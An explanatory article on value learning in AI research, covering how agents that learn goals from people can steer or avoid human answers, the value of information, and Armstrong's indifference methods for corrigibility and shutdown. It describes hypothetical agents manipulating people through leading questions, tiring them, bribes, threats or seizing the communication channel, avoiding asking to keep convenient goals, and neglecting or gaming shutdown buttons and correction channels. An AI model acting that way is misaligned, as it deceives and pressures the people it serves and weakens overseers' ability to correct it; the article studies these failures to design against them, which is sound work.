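# Manipulation-proof value learning and the incentive to ask what people want

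## What a value learner is, and the two ways it can go wrong

In artificial intelligence research, a value learner is an agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions) that does not know exactly what its goals should be and learns them as it works, often by asking people. Researchers proposed such agents because nobody knows how to write down in advance everything people want from a capable machine. But if an agent's goals depend on the answers it receives, it may gain by influencing those answers. Much of the theory of value learning deals with removing this incentive, and some designs that remove it also leave the agent with no reason to ask anything.

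### Reward functions, and why designers want agents to learn them

The theory represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome. (Older papers use the term "utility function".) *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this formally for an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The full sequence of actions and observations is a complete history, and a reward function assigns a real number to each one.

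An agent seldom knows which history will follow from its actions, so it compares plans by their expected reward. To calculate this, it multiplies the reward for each possible history by that history's probability and adds the results. For example, a plan that yields 10 with probability one half and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 5. Researchers who write that an agent "expects" 5 mean only that this calculation gives 5.

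Good reward functions are hard to write. Armstrong and colleagues explain that designers usually begin with a simple proxy, see the agent find an easy way to score well on it without doing what they intended, then patch the proxy and try again. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the same problem with a more ambitious goal. A designer would like to tell a machine to find a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic, but naive attempts to state such an instruction formally usually reward behaviour nobody intended.

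One response is to let the agent learn its reward function from people. If it did all its learning before it started work, nobody could correct the mistakes that only appear in use. Armstrong and colleagues therefore study an agent with "one life", which learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already studied how this affects the agent's incentives. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), he wrote that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values when it learns others. Without any values, it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. An agent that learns its values while acting therefore acts on provisional goals, and those goals affect how it learns the rest.

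A formula from Armstrong and colleagues shows where the difficulty enters. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $h$ for a complete history and $R$ for a candidate reward function. A value learner picks the policy with the highest value of

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

The learning process, $P(R\mid h)$, gives the probability of each reward function $R$ given the history $h$, which includes the agent's own actions. The agent can therefore raise its total reward by doing well according to a given reward function, or by acting so that an easier reward function counts as the right one.

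### The household robot

Suppose a household owns a robot that can do one job a day, tidying or cooking. The robot does not know which job the household wants and gives each possibility a probability of one half. If the household wants tidying, tidying is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. If it wants cooking, cooking is worth 4 and anything else is worth 0. Asking does not reduce these values.

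Without asking, the robot expects ½ × 10 = 5 from tidying and ½ × 4 = 2 from cooking, so it tidies. Suppose instead that it asks first and the household gives an honest and perfect answer. Half the time the answer is "tidy" and the robot earns 10, and half the time it is "cook" and the robot earns 4. Before hearing the answer, it therefore expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. The question is worth 7 − 5 = 2, which decision theorists call the value of information. The robot gains only because the answer might change what it does. If it would tidy whatever the household said, the question would be worth nothing.

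So far the robot's interests and the household's coincide. They come apart if the robot can force the answer "tidy".

| What the robot does | What the robot expects | What the household gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks without asking | 2 | 2 |
| Tidies without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Asks, hears the truth, acts on it | 7 | 7 |
| Forces the answer "tidy", then tidies | 10 | 5 |

### Steering the answer

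The 10 in the last row depends on how the designers defined the correct goal. If they decided that the right reward function is whichever one the household names, the robot is an answer-defined learner, a value learner whose correct reward function is whatever answer it receives. Designers can build one by accident, because "do what the user says" looks like a faithful way to specify deference. For such a robot, the word "tidy" makes tidying right, however the household came to say it. Forcing the word beats honest asking by 10 − 7 = 3, so the robot would force it whenever doing so reduced its own reward by less than 3. The household's actual wishes haven't changed, so it gets 5, the same as if the robot had never asked.

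The gain is half the difference between the values of the two jobs, 10 and 4. If cooking were also worth 10, an honest answer would already bring the robot 10, so forcing the answer would add nothing.

"Forcing" can be subtle. Armstrong imagines an agent with a good model of the people around it. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use ambiguous words and leading questions. It could also choose its hypothetical cases carefully. Armstrong's example is the trolley problem, in which people react quite differently to diverting a train onto one person and to pushing one person in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple examples could collect the ones that generalise in the direction it prefers. At the extreme, his list includes bribes, threats and seizing the communication channel. The milder methods are harder to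 police because an onlooker could mistake any of them for ordinary conversation.

An agent can also steer its own learning by not asking. Suppose the answer-defined robot is already sure from hints that the household would say "cook". If it asks, cooking becomes the right goal and it expects 4. If it doesn't ask, its goal remains an even mixture of the two reward functions, under which tidying is still worth 5, so it tidies without asking. Armstrong's own example is "Cake or Death", named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is undecided whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it predicts that people would tell it that cake is moral. Asking is worth 1 to it, while not asking is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask and kills three people. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

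Armstrong and colleagues reproduced both kinds of behaviour in a small simulation on a grid of twelve squares, in which a child chooses a career. A pile of money next to the starting square gives a reward of 10 under the "banker" reward function, a stethoscope on the other side gives 1 under the "doctor" one, and every turn subtracts 0.1. The first parent the child visits determines which reward function is correct. Until then, each has probability one half. The researchers trained the agents by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method.

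In one run the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The trained agent walks to the mother, walks back for the money, and scores 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker function, but the money counts only half unless the mother has said "banker". The agent could already predict her answer, so it learns nothing from the visit. It goes to her to make the banker function its goal, because that function rewards taking the money. In another run both parents always say "doctor". This agent visits neither parent and takes the money. It credits itself with 4.9, but it has earned −0.1 under the doctor function, which either parent would have confirmed.

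These results come from toy examples, with rewards the researchers chose to bring the problem out. They show what an agent will do if it is good at optimising a goal defined by the answers it gets. They don't show how often real systems have such goals.

### Having no reason to ask

Designers can remove the gain from steering by making sure that no answer changes the agent's expected reward. One way is to add a constant, called a compensation term, whenever the agent's reward function changes, so that the agent neither gains nor loses expected reward from the change. With these terms, the robot expects 5 whether it forces the answer "tidy", asks honestly, or goes straight to work. This removes the gain of 3 from forcing the answer, but also the gain of 2 from asking.

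Unlike the agent in Cake or Death, which avoids asking because it would lose by hearing the answer, the compensated robot neither gains nor loses by hearing it, so any small consideration can decide whether it asks. If it would lose 0.1 by walking to the next room to ask, it does not go. It is also indifferent to when it gets the answer, even though an answer in the morning could still change the day's work and one at night could not. Nor does it have a reason to keep the means of being corrected in working order. Armstrong notes that an agent indifferent to its own off button would not set out to disable the button, but might dismantle it if it needed the raw materials.

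An agent like this acts on its first guess. The robot tidies, and if the household wanted cooking, it earns 0 instead of a possible 4 every day until somebody objects. It then switches without resistance, an advantage over the answer-defined robot that has extracted its "tidy" and treats the question as closed. But people have to notice that something is wrong, work out that the cause is a mistaken goal (and not, say, a broken stove), and tell the robot. With a missing dinner this is easy. It is much harder when the results take months to show, or when people handed over the task because they could not check it themselves, and those are the cases where asking at the outset would have helped most.

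The household gets 5 on average from a robot that steers and the same from a robot that never asks, whereas honest asking would have brought it 7. Making the robot indifferent stops it from steering and putting pressure on people, and makes it easier to correct. That may well be worth doing, but the household still gets 5 instead of 7.

### Where the worry comes from

Armstrong's paper for a January 2015 workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, already contains both halves of the problem. Its main subject is steering, which he calls "motivated value selection". He sets out conditions under which an agent could not gain from steering, then adds that such an agent would still look for information about values to make better decisions, but that "it has no extra desire for knowing its values". On its own, this is a small concession, because a household robot of this kind would still value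 an honest answer at 2, though no higher. He concedes more about a second design, built on compensation terms, writing that the approach "allows only indifference".

His later post *Learning values versus indifference* shows both failures on one graph. The horizontal axis is the agent's probability that a given reward function is correct, and the vertical axis is the reward it expects. For an ordinary value learner that is about to hear the answer, the graph is a sloping straight line, which runs from 3 to 1 in Armstrong's example. The household robot's line would run from 4, when it is sure that the household wants cooking, to 10, when it is sure of tidying. At a probability of one half, the robot expects 7 if it will hear the answer and 5 if it won't. That gap gives it a reason to ask and to keep the channel open, while the slope gives it a reason to push the answer towards "tidy". An indifferent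 agent's line is flat with no gap beneath it, so the agent has no motive to manipulate the learning process or to preserve it.

A reader commenting on *Learning values versus indifference* argued that the agent manipulates people only because it treats their word as the truth about what is right, rather than as evidence. In the reader's example, an agent that learns about morality from button presses will press its own buttons if it thinks the presses and morality are the same thing. Armstrong was looking for a compromise that would remove the slope and keep the gap, but he reported that he could not yet get one to work.

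## Calculating what a question is worth to the agent

An honest answer was worth 2 to the household robot, because it expected 7 if it heard one and 5 if it did not. The same calculation works for any question, any number of candidate goals and any list of actions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for assistants built on language models, which must decide at each turn whether to ask the user something or get on with the job:

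1. Work out the expected reward of each available action under the agent's present beliefs. The highest is what the agent expects if it acts now.
2. For each answer the agent might hear, revise the probabilities in the light of that answer and find the highest expected reward again.
3. Average the results of step 2, weighting each by the probability of hearing that answer.
4. Subtract the result of step 1. The difference is the value of information.
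5. Subtract the cost of asking, measured in the same units. If anything is left, ask.

In symbols, write $b(R)$ for the probability the agent gives to reward function $R$, and $M(b)$ for the most it can expect with those beliefs:

$$M(b)=\max_a\sum_R b(R)\,R(a).$$

If an answer $y$ changes the beliefs from $b$ to $b_y$, the question is worth

$$\sum_y P(y)\,M(b_y)-M(b).$$

Suppose the robot can only ask a distracted teenager, who reports the household's wish correctly 80% of the time. Half the time the robot hears "tidy", gives tidying a probability of 0.8, and expects a payoff of 8 from it. The other half of the time it hears "cook". Cooking is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and tidying 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it cooks. The average of 8 and 3.2 is 5.6, which is 0.6 more than the 5 the robot expects from tidying without asking, so the question is worth 0.6. The robot should ask if interrupting the teenager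 lowers the payoff by 0.1, but it should tidy without asking if the interruption lowers the payoff by 1.

Dong and colleagues measure the burden of asking by the user's time and effort. They also vary the stakes, giving a correct guess in an animal guessing game a value of 1 and a correct medical diagnosis a value of 10. The same degree of doubt therefore justifies more questions about the diagnosis. An assistant that asks until its confidence passes a fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes.

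### Why the value is never negative

Asking a question that carries no penalty cannot lower the robot's expected reward. This holds if the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence), treats the answer as evidence about something the question does not alter, and then takes the action it expects to be best.

Let $p$ be the probability that the household wants tidying. The expected reward is $10p$ for tidying and $4(1-p)$ for cooking. Plotted against $p$, these are two straight lines that cross at $p=2/7$, or about 29%. The robot always chooses the job with the higher expected reward, so the reward it can expect follows the cooking line down to the crossing and the tidying line up from there. With more actions there are more lines, and the reward it can expect follows whichever is highest at each $p$.

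A curve made in this way is convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two of its points never passes below it. For any belief between two others, consider the action that is best at the middle one. Because that action's line is straight, its value in the middle is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. The agent can do at least as well as this action at each end, so the weighted average of the best values at the ends is at least as high as the best value in the middle.

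An answer moves a sound learner from a middle belief to one of the ends. The teenager's "tidy" or "cook" takes the robot from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances, and these average to 0.5 again. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any honest question. What the agent expects if it asks is thus a point on the straight line, and what it expects if it doesn't ask is the point on the curve beneath. The value of information is the vertical gap between them, which can be zero but never negative. (Proposals to pay an agent for accurate beliefs rely on convexity too.)

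In *Learning values versus indifference*, Armstrong argued in the opposite direction, from the harmlessness of information to convexity. He took a curve $f$ of expected reward and three beliefs, $p_1<p_2<p_3$. An agent at $p_2$ is about to receive information that will move it to either $p_1$ or $p_3$, so its expected reward lies on the line joining $f(p_1)$ and $f(p_3)$. Armstrong reasoned that extra information cannot make the agent worse off in expectation, so this line is at or above $f(p_2)$ and the curve is convex. The derivation is sound, but it assumes that information is harmless, so anyone who doubts that assumption needs the argument from straight lines instead.

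Armstrong's curve bends smoothly because he lets the agent compromise between goals. An agent with a good compromise available has less reason to ask. Suppose the robot in the running example also had a third job, worth 8 if the household wants tidying and 3 if it wants cooking. At even odds, the robot would expect 5.5 from this job, so a perfect answer would be worth 1.5 to it instead of 2.

The result also covers decisions made in several steps. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that adding an observation to what an agent already knows never lowers the value it expects from its best action. The proof fixes any one action, which the agent could still take once better informed. The paper describes the result as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem, a general result about comparing sources of information.

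### Good's theorem and its conditions

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967, in a three-page note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the puzzle behind it, which came from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse with two probabilities of a win, one based only on the jockey and the other on everything known about the race. Each is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the better-informed one. Good proved that a bettor who looks at free evidence before choosing expects to do at least as well as one who doesn't, and strictly better unless the same act would be best whatever the evidence showed. Torsell found a related argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had sketched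 the idea in the 1920s, and Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reproduces the convex curve Ramsey drew.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the theorem to setting taxes. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state separately achieves at least as much good across the country as one that picks a single regime for all of them, since it could give every state the same regime. The states correspond to the possible answers, and asking first lets the agent choose a separate action for each answer.

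Good's proof depends on conditions that a value learner can violate. One is that the evidence is free, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, along with money.

Looking must also leave the facts as they were. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it and so uses it up. When an answer-defined learner asks a question, it likewise changes the fact it is asking about, which is why asking was worth −0.5 to the agent in Cake or Death that foresaw the answer "cake". A sound learner with the same foresight would already believe that cake was right, and would lose nothing by hearing the answer.

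The agent must be able to ignore what it hears. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for an agent that has to act on it. The proof concerns cautious agents that work with a range of probabilities, but the same thing can happen to the household robot, which uses ordinary ones. If the teenager is right only 60% of the time and the robot has to obey, it expects 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 from asking, less than the 5 it would get by tidying without asking. A robot that could weigh the answer as evidence would tidy whatever the teenager said and still expect 5.

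Finally, the agent must know that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but then picks the worst option, and so would be wise to avoid evidence.

An agent that judges its later acts by its present values breaks this last condition. Armstrong calls this mistake "naive Cake or Death". Here the agent considers both answers equally likely. If it asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and will be sure by then that the act is right, so asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, against 1.5 for not asking. But the naive agent scores both outcomes by its present half-and-half mixture of values. One cake counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5, which averages to 1, so it does not ask.

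The household robot would make the same mistake. By its present mixture, tidying is worth 5 and cooking 2. Asking would lead it to do each job half the time, for an average of 3.5, so it would rather tidy at once for 5. By the same mixture, a future robot that hears "cook" and cooks looks like Skyrms's compulsive loser, giving up 3 for no reason. The remedy is to score each later act by the beliefs the agent will hold when it acts. In the formula for a value learner, this means keeping the term $P(R\mid h)$, which depends on the whole history. Armstrong shows that the error comes from replacing this term with a probability that is the same in every possible future, and warns that designers can easily do so without noticing.

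Ahmed and Salow also question whether an agent always knows what evidence it has received. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can narrow the position down to three neighbouring directions, but cannot tell which three. If the hand is at 53, the glance narrows it down to 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Suppose a bet on "even" and a bet on "odd" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Wherever the hand is, the glance makes the wrong bet look good, so it is better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether perception works like this. A robot avoids the problem if it records an answer as one of two words and knows how often it mishears, but a robot that guesses what people want from a glance or a tone of voice might not.

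### When even a sound learner does not care

The theorem leaves room for a value of exactly zero, which occurs more often than one might expect. Let $r$ be the chance that the teenager's answer is right. After hearing "cook", the robot expects $4r$ from cooking and $10(1-r)$ from tidying. Cooking wins only if $r$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Above that point the answer is worth $7r-5$, which gives 0.6 at 80% and 2 at 100%. Below it, the robot tidies whatever it hears and the question is worth nothing. (An informant who was wrong more than 71% of the time would be useful again, since the robot could do the opposite.)

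If an answer is right 70% of the time, a "no" would cut the probability that the household wants tidying from 50% to 30%. The robot would still tidy at 30%, so it has no reason to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the agent has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. Permission matters because a robot might be sure that the household wants dinner and still need to ask before using the stove.

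Two questions can be worth asking together even if neither is worth asking alone. Suppose two members of the household are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If both say "cook", the probability that tidying is wanted falls to about 16%, and the robot cooks. Asking both is worth about 0.53, while asking either alone is worth nothing. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so an agent using it would ask neither.

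Confidence reduces the value of even a perfect answer:

| Probability that the household wants tidying | Best job without asking | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward after a perfect answer | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | cook | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 29% (2/7) | either | 2.86 | 5.71 | 2.86 |
| 50% | tidy | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 90% | tidy | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | tidy | 10 | 10 | 0 |

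The answer is worth most when the two jobs look equally good to the robot. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) similarly shows that information is most valuable when several actions are equally good and it can break the tie. Here the tie is at 29% rather than 50%, because the robot has more to lose by failing to tidy than by failing to cook.

At 90% confidence, a perfectly reliable answer is worth only 0.4. An imperfect answer has to be right about 96% of the time to be worth anything, because the robot would not cook in response to a less reliable "cook". The same calculation explains why some agents stop deferring to people once they are confident.

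All these figures use the robot's own probabilities. If the robot is 90% sure when the household is in fact equally likely to want either job, it calculates that it loses 0.4 by not asking, while the household loses 2 on average. Good's theorem guarantees that a free question never looks like a bad idea to the agent, but not that the agent will see how much it needs to ask. An overconfident robot's calculation gives it no reason to check those probabilities.

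Even an agent that is sure of its goal may have reason to keep asking, because it may not have thought through its options. London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a counterpart of Good's theorem for refining an option into more specific ones. Suppose the robot is certain that the household wants tidying, which it values at 10, and then realises that it could tidy either the kitchen or the study. If one turns out to be worth 12 and the other 8, which average to the original 10, the robot can now choose the one worth 12. The paper shows that refining the best option has a strictly positive expected value, as long as the agent thinks the finer options might differ in value and its present valuation equals the average of the valuations it expects to reach. When each refinement takes effort and the gains shrink, the agent should continue until the next gain would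 no longer be worth the effort.

### Whether it matters when the agent asks

Suppose the household wants the same job done two days in a row, and the robot learns nothing from the first day's result. If it asks before starting, it expects 7 + 7 = 14. If it tidies on the first day and asks before the second, it expects 5 + 7 = 12. If it never asks, it expects 5 + 5 = 10. An answer is worth 4 before the first day and 2 before the second, so the robot has a reason to ask at once.

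A question that is not worth asking for a single job can also become worth asking if the job repeats. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 3. The undecided robot gains 2 a day from the answer, so it should not ask for one day's work but should ask for two. The robot that is 90% confident gains 0.4 a day, so it should ask only if it will do the same task for at least eight days.

Discounting, which means giving less weight to later rewards, lowers the value of asking. Suppose the task repeats indefinitely and each day's reward counts 90% as much as the previous day's. The confident robot's gains from asking then add up to 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, so a question that reduces reward by 3 is worthwhile. At 80%, the gains add up to 2, and the robot never asks.

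Discounting can also affect when a robot asks about a single job. If the job has to wait for the answer, a robot that discounts by 10% a day expects 7 from asking today and 6.3 from asking tomorrow, so it asks today. But if the job is fixed for Friday and asking carries a penalty, the robot would rather take the penalty on Friday than on Monday, so it puts off asking.

Without discounting, a sound learner with one job to do on Friday is indifferent between asking on Monday and on Friday morning, provided that asking lowers its reward by the same amount on either day and nothing it does in between depends on the answer. Its expected reward is 7 either way. If there were a 10% chance that the family would leave before Friday and be out of reach, waiting would lower its expected reward by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so it would be better to ask on Monday. Waiting can also be better, for example if the robot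 expects to find a note on the fridge by Thursday that answers the question.

A late answer is worth less when the agent has already done work it can't undo. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a late answer is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work that the agent can still recover. After the first of the robot's two days, half the work can no longer be recovered, so the limit is 4 × ½ = 2, exactly what the late answer was worth. If the first day's job also fixed the second day's, nothing would be recoverable and the late answer would be worth nothing.

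Gulati and colleagues tested the idea on language-model agents by withholding part of the instructions and supplying it at a set point in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. On one set of tool-use tasks, they measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. This was 0.40 for agents that never learned the missing goal and 0.80 for agents that had it from the start. It was 0.78 when agents received the goal after 10% of the work, 0.50 after 30% and 0.39 after 70%. Information about the goal, which is what a value learner asks about, lost its usefulness faster than information about which data to use.

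Some late answers seemed to do harm. Agents that learned which data to use after 90% of the work scored 0.25, against 0.33 for agents that never found out. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because a sound learner could have ignored the late message, and reworking a nearly finished task takes extra effort. The samples were also small. On code-repair tasks, learning about a missing constraint at 90% still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68.

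If people can easily correct the agent, the advantage of asking first may disappear. Suppose a question lowers the household's payoff by 1, so a robot that asks first expects 7 − 1 = 6. If it tidies straight away and that was wrong, the household complains, which also lowers the payoff by 1, and the robot still has time to cook. It needs correcting only half the time, so it expects 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 and should act first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into an assistant, which counts a likely correction as information gained by acting. When users could correct its answers to ambiguous queries, the assistant often calculated that asking first would add nothing. This reasoning depends on the user noticing the mistake and there being time to fix it, so a robot should ask first if tidying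 could mean throwing out the dinner ingredients.

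## Making the agent indifferent to changes in its values

The answer-defined robot could gain 3 by forcing the answer "tidy". Compensation terms remove this gain without changing how the correct goal is defined.

The idea of indifference came from work on off switches. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined an AI with uncertain motives, watched by a person holding a detonator. Before misbehaving, the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which would hardly slow down a very capable AI. Armstrong argued in 2015 against making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, because this belief is hard to define and false beliefs in a powerful system could have dangerous effects. His method changes what the AI values instead, and he later realised that it also works for changes of goal.

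### How the compensation works

Suppose an agent is pursuing a reward function $u$, and people tell it to pursue $v$. From then on it scores itself by

$$v-E(v\mid\text{switch})+E(u\mid\text{no switch}),$$

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. In the household example, $u$ is the robot's even mixture of the two goals, under which tidying is worth 5 and cooking 2. If the household says "cook", the robot calculates its score in three steps:

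1. It scores its work by the cooking reward function. It cooks, which is worth 4.
2. It subtracts $E(v\mid\text{switch})$, the reward it can expect under the new goal once it has switched. This is also 4.
3. It adds $E(u\mid\text{no switch})$, the reward it could have expected under the old goal if nobody had said anything. This is 5.

The total is 5. If the household says "tidy", the total is 10 − 10 + 5, which is also 5. The two added terms are fixed by the time the robot chooses a job, so they do not affect its choice. If the household says "cook", cooking scores 5 and tidying scores 1, so the robot cooks.

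The total stays constant because the formula subtracts exactly what the agent expects to earn under $v$. That leaves only $E(u\mid\text{no switch})$, which is what the agent would expect to earn without the switch.

An agent that is certain it will switch values could not calculate what would happen if it didn't. Armstrong therefore sends the instruction to switch through a random process that nearly always delivers it but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The agent can then calculate what would happen if the instruction were blocked, without believing anything false.

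His online post *Proper value learning through indifference* compares the compensation to a bargain between donors. Someone gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and values a donation to Oxfam a tenth as much. Anyone who wants the £10 to go to Oxfam can offer to give £9 to the malaria charity, and the donor then has no reason to refuse the switch or to push for it.

The post also explains why compensation of this kind does not quite work for changes of goal. The compensation covers only the loss measured by the old goal. Judged by its present mixture, the robot would lose 5 − 2 = 3 by hearing "cook", so it would receive 3 and score 4 + 3 = 7 after the switch. It would lose nothing by hearing "tidy" and would score 10, so it would still rather hear "tidy". Subtracting what the robot will score by the new goal, instead of by the old one, removes this difference.

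Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a case where compensation stops an agent from steering. A robot at the door of a concert hall gives wristbands to adults, and later it sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the audience are adults, and the robot's guess from a person's looks is right two thirds of the time. Human staff check 1% of people at random. The robot gets a reward of −1 for each mistake they find and +1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband.

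A robot that adds up these rewards gives everybody a wristband, because that earns it 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for going by looks. With a compensation term between the two jobs, the robot gains nothing from later sales while it works at the door, so it goes by looks. When it moves to the bar, it serves whoever has a wristband.

### Why the agent stops asking

The robot at the door can also ask for identification, which lowers its reward by 1. If it goes by looks, it has a one-in-three chance of making a mistake and a 1% chance that somebody checks, so it expects to lose 1/300. With the compensation term, it expects no other loss from not asking. It would ask only if asking lowered its reward by less than 1/300, so it doesn't ask, even though a third of the people who look old enough are under age.

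The household robot has even less reason to ask. In the two-day example, the household wants the same job done on both days:

| When the robot asks | What the indifferent robot expects | What the household gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first day | 10 | 14 |
| Before the second day | 10 | 12 |
| Never | 10 | 10 |

If the robot asks first and hears "cook", it scores 8 for two days of cooking, subtracts 8 and adds the 10 it would have expected from tidying, ending with 10. If it tidies on the first day, then asks and hears "cook", it can score only 4 under the new goal, so it subtracts 4 and again ends with 10. Asking first would leave the household 4 better off but would not raise the robot's total.

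With compensation, the agent expects the same reward after every possible answer to any question as it does now, so the value of information is zero no matter how much is at stake or how reliable the answer is. If asking lowers its reward even slightly, it never asks.

Until it switches, the robot does everything an ordinary agent with the goal $u$ would do, so it would still make an effort to find out where the vacuum cleaner is. But $u$ gives each of the household's possible wishes a fixed weight of one half, and only a switch can change those weights. The robot will therefore make no effort to find out whether anyone wants it to tidy.

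A slightly imperfect compensation would restore some incentive to ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete the compensation without expecting to lose anything. To make the arrangement more stable, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under the new goal. If the robot subtracted only 99%, it would score 5.1 after "tidy" and 5.04 after "cook", compared with 5 if it heard nothing. An honest question would raise its expected score by 0.07, so it would ask if asking lowered the score by less than that. But forcing the answer "tidy" would add a further 0.03, so the incentive to manipulate the answer would return as well.

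### What else the agent neglects

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. It should preferably help its programmers to change it or turn it off. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it builds should accept correction too.

They tested compensation on an agent with a shutdown button, which pursues its normal goal until somebody presses the button and a shutdown goal afterwards. The compensated agent does shut down when told, and it will not give up any reward to make a press more or less likely. But the same proof shows that it will not give up any reward to stay easy to shut down. It will choose an action that is even slightly better for its normal goal, no matter how much worse that action is for an orderly shutdown.

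One example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. If making the machines stop when somebody presses the button takes any extra time, the agent leaves that feature out.

The household robot would do the same with a small cleaning machine that could take over some of the tidying. If one model obeys the household and another ignores it but tidies better by 0.01, the robot picks the second. If the household later says "cook", the machine may clear away a half-made dinner. This lowers the reward the robot can expect from cooking, but it lowers the amount the formula subtracts by just as much, so the two changes cancel. Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure. But Armstrong's formula does produce it, and he lists it among the problems of his approach, though he thinks a small change might solve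 them.

An indifferent agent also has no incentive to maintain the channel people use to correct it. If the household gives its instructions over an intercom and the battery runs flat, the robot has no reason to replace the battery or mention it.

The agent will also sacrifice its later goals for a tiny gain in its current one. Suppose the robot is tidying and knows the household will ask it to cook this evening. It would still throw out the dinner ingredients if that improved the tidying by 0.01. Armstrong calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because an agent that protected its later goals would no longer be indifferent to them.

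An indifferent agent can also plan for a future it knows will not happen. Suppose the robot can tidy today for a reward of 5, or wait for a better vacuum cleaner and tidy tomorrow for a reward of 6. It knows that its goal will have changed to cooking by tomorrow. Armstrong proves that an indifferent agent waits in such a case, because it compares the two options as if its goal would never change. It then switches to cooking and never tidies.

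Poorly timed compensation can give the agent a reason to seek correction. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's compensation for being shut down is what it would expect if nobody pressed the button. They imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. Instead, it can build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation is 10, and the agent expects 10 however the coin lands. An agent that could not reach its button might do damage after every piece of bad luck so that somebody would shut it down.

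Armstrong's formula avoids this if the agent calculates the compensation when the switch happens, using everything it knows by then. The agent would know from the press that the coin had landed tails, so its compensation would be zero and it would gain nothing from the arm.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare this approach with a later version, causal indifference. A causally indifferent agent scores each plan by adding how well it would do if people told it to carry on and how well it would do if they told it to stop, ignoring its own influence on which instruction arrives. A household robot built this way would keep the dinner ingredients, because keeping them scores 10 for the instruction "tidy" and 4 for "cook", while throwing them out scores 10.01 and 0. It would also avoid helpers that ignore the household. But the calculation assumes that an instruction arrives whatever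 the robot does, so the robot still has no reason to ask for one. Carey and Everitt add that it has no incentive to give people the information they need to choose the right instruction.

### Letting people do the asking and telling

An agent that never asks may still be good enough, because people can tell it what they want. If the household says "cook" or "tidy" before the first day, the household gets 14 over the two days, as much as it would from a robot that asked. The indifferent robot changes its goal as soon as it is told, and it has no incentive to press anyone for an answer. Not asking does little harm when people understand the work and can watch it.

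*Proper value learning through indifference* also argues against making an agent eager to learn, because nobody knows how an agent with a strong desire for better values would go about getting them. Armstrong thinks it safer to make the agent indifferent and to put any wish to learn in a separate part that designers can adjust. A commenter on the post adds that an agent would ideally learn about a true goal that its actions can't alter, but nobody knows how to define one safely. An input field that programmers fill in is much easier to define, and indifference keeps the agent from tampering with it. Designers can also add the compensation without understanding the agent's reward function, and Armstrong and O'Rourke expect it to keep working in agents much more capable than the people in charge of them.

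Another commenter objected that such an AI does not learn values but passively accepts whatever values others give it, even a saboteur. Armstrong replied that the AI accepts only changes made in the way its designers specified and resists all others. This helps against most tampering, but the AI would not resist a saboteur who gained control of the approved channel.

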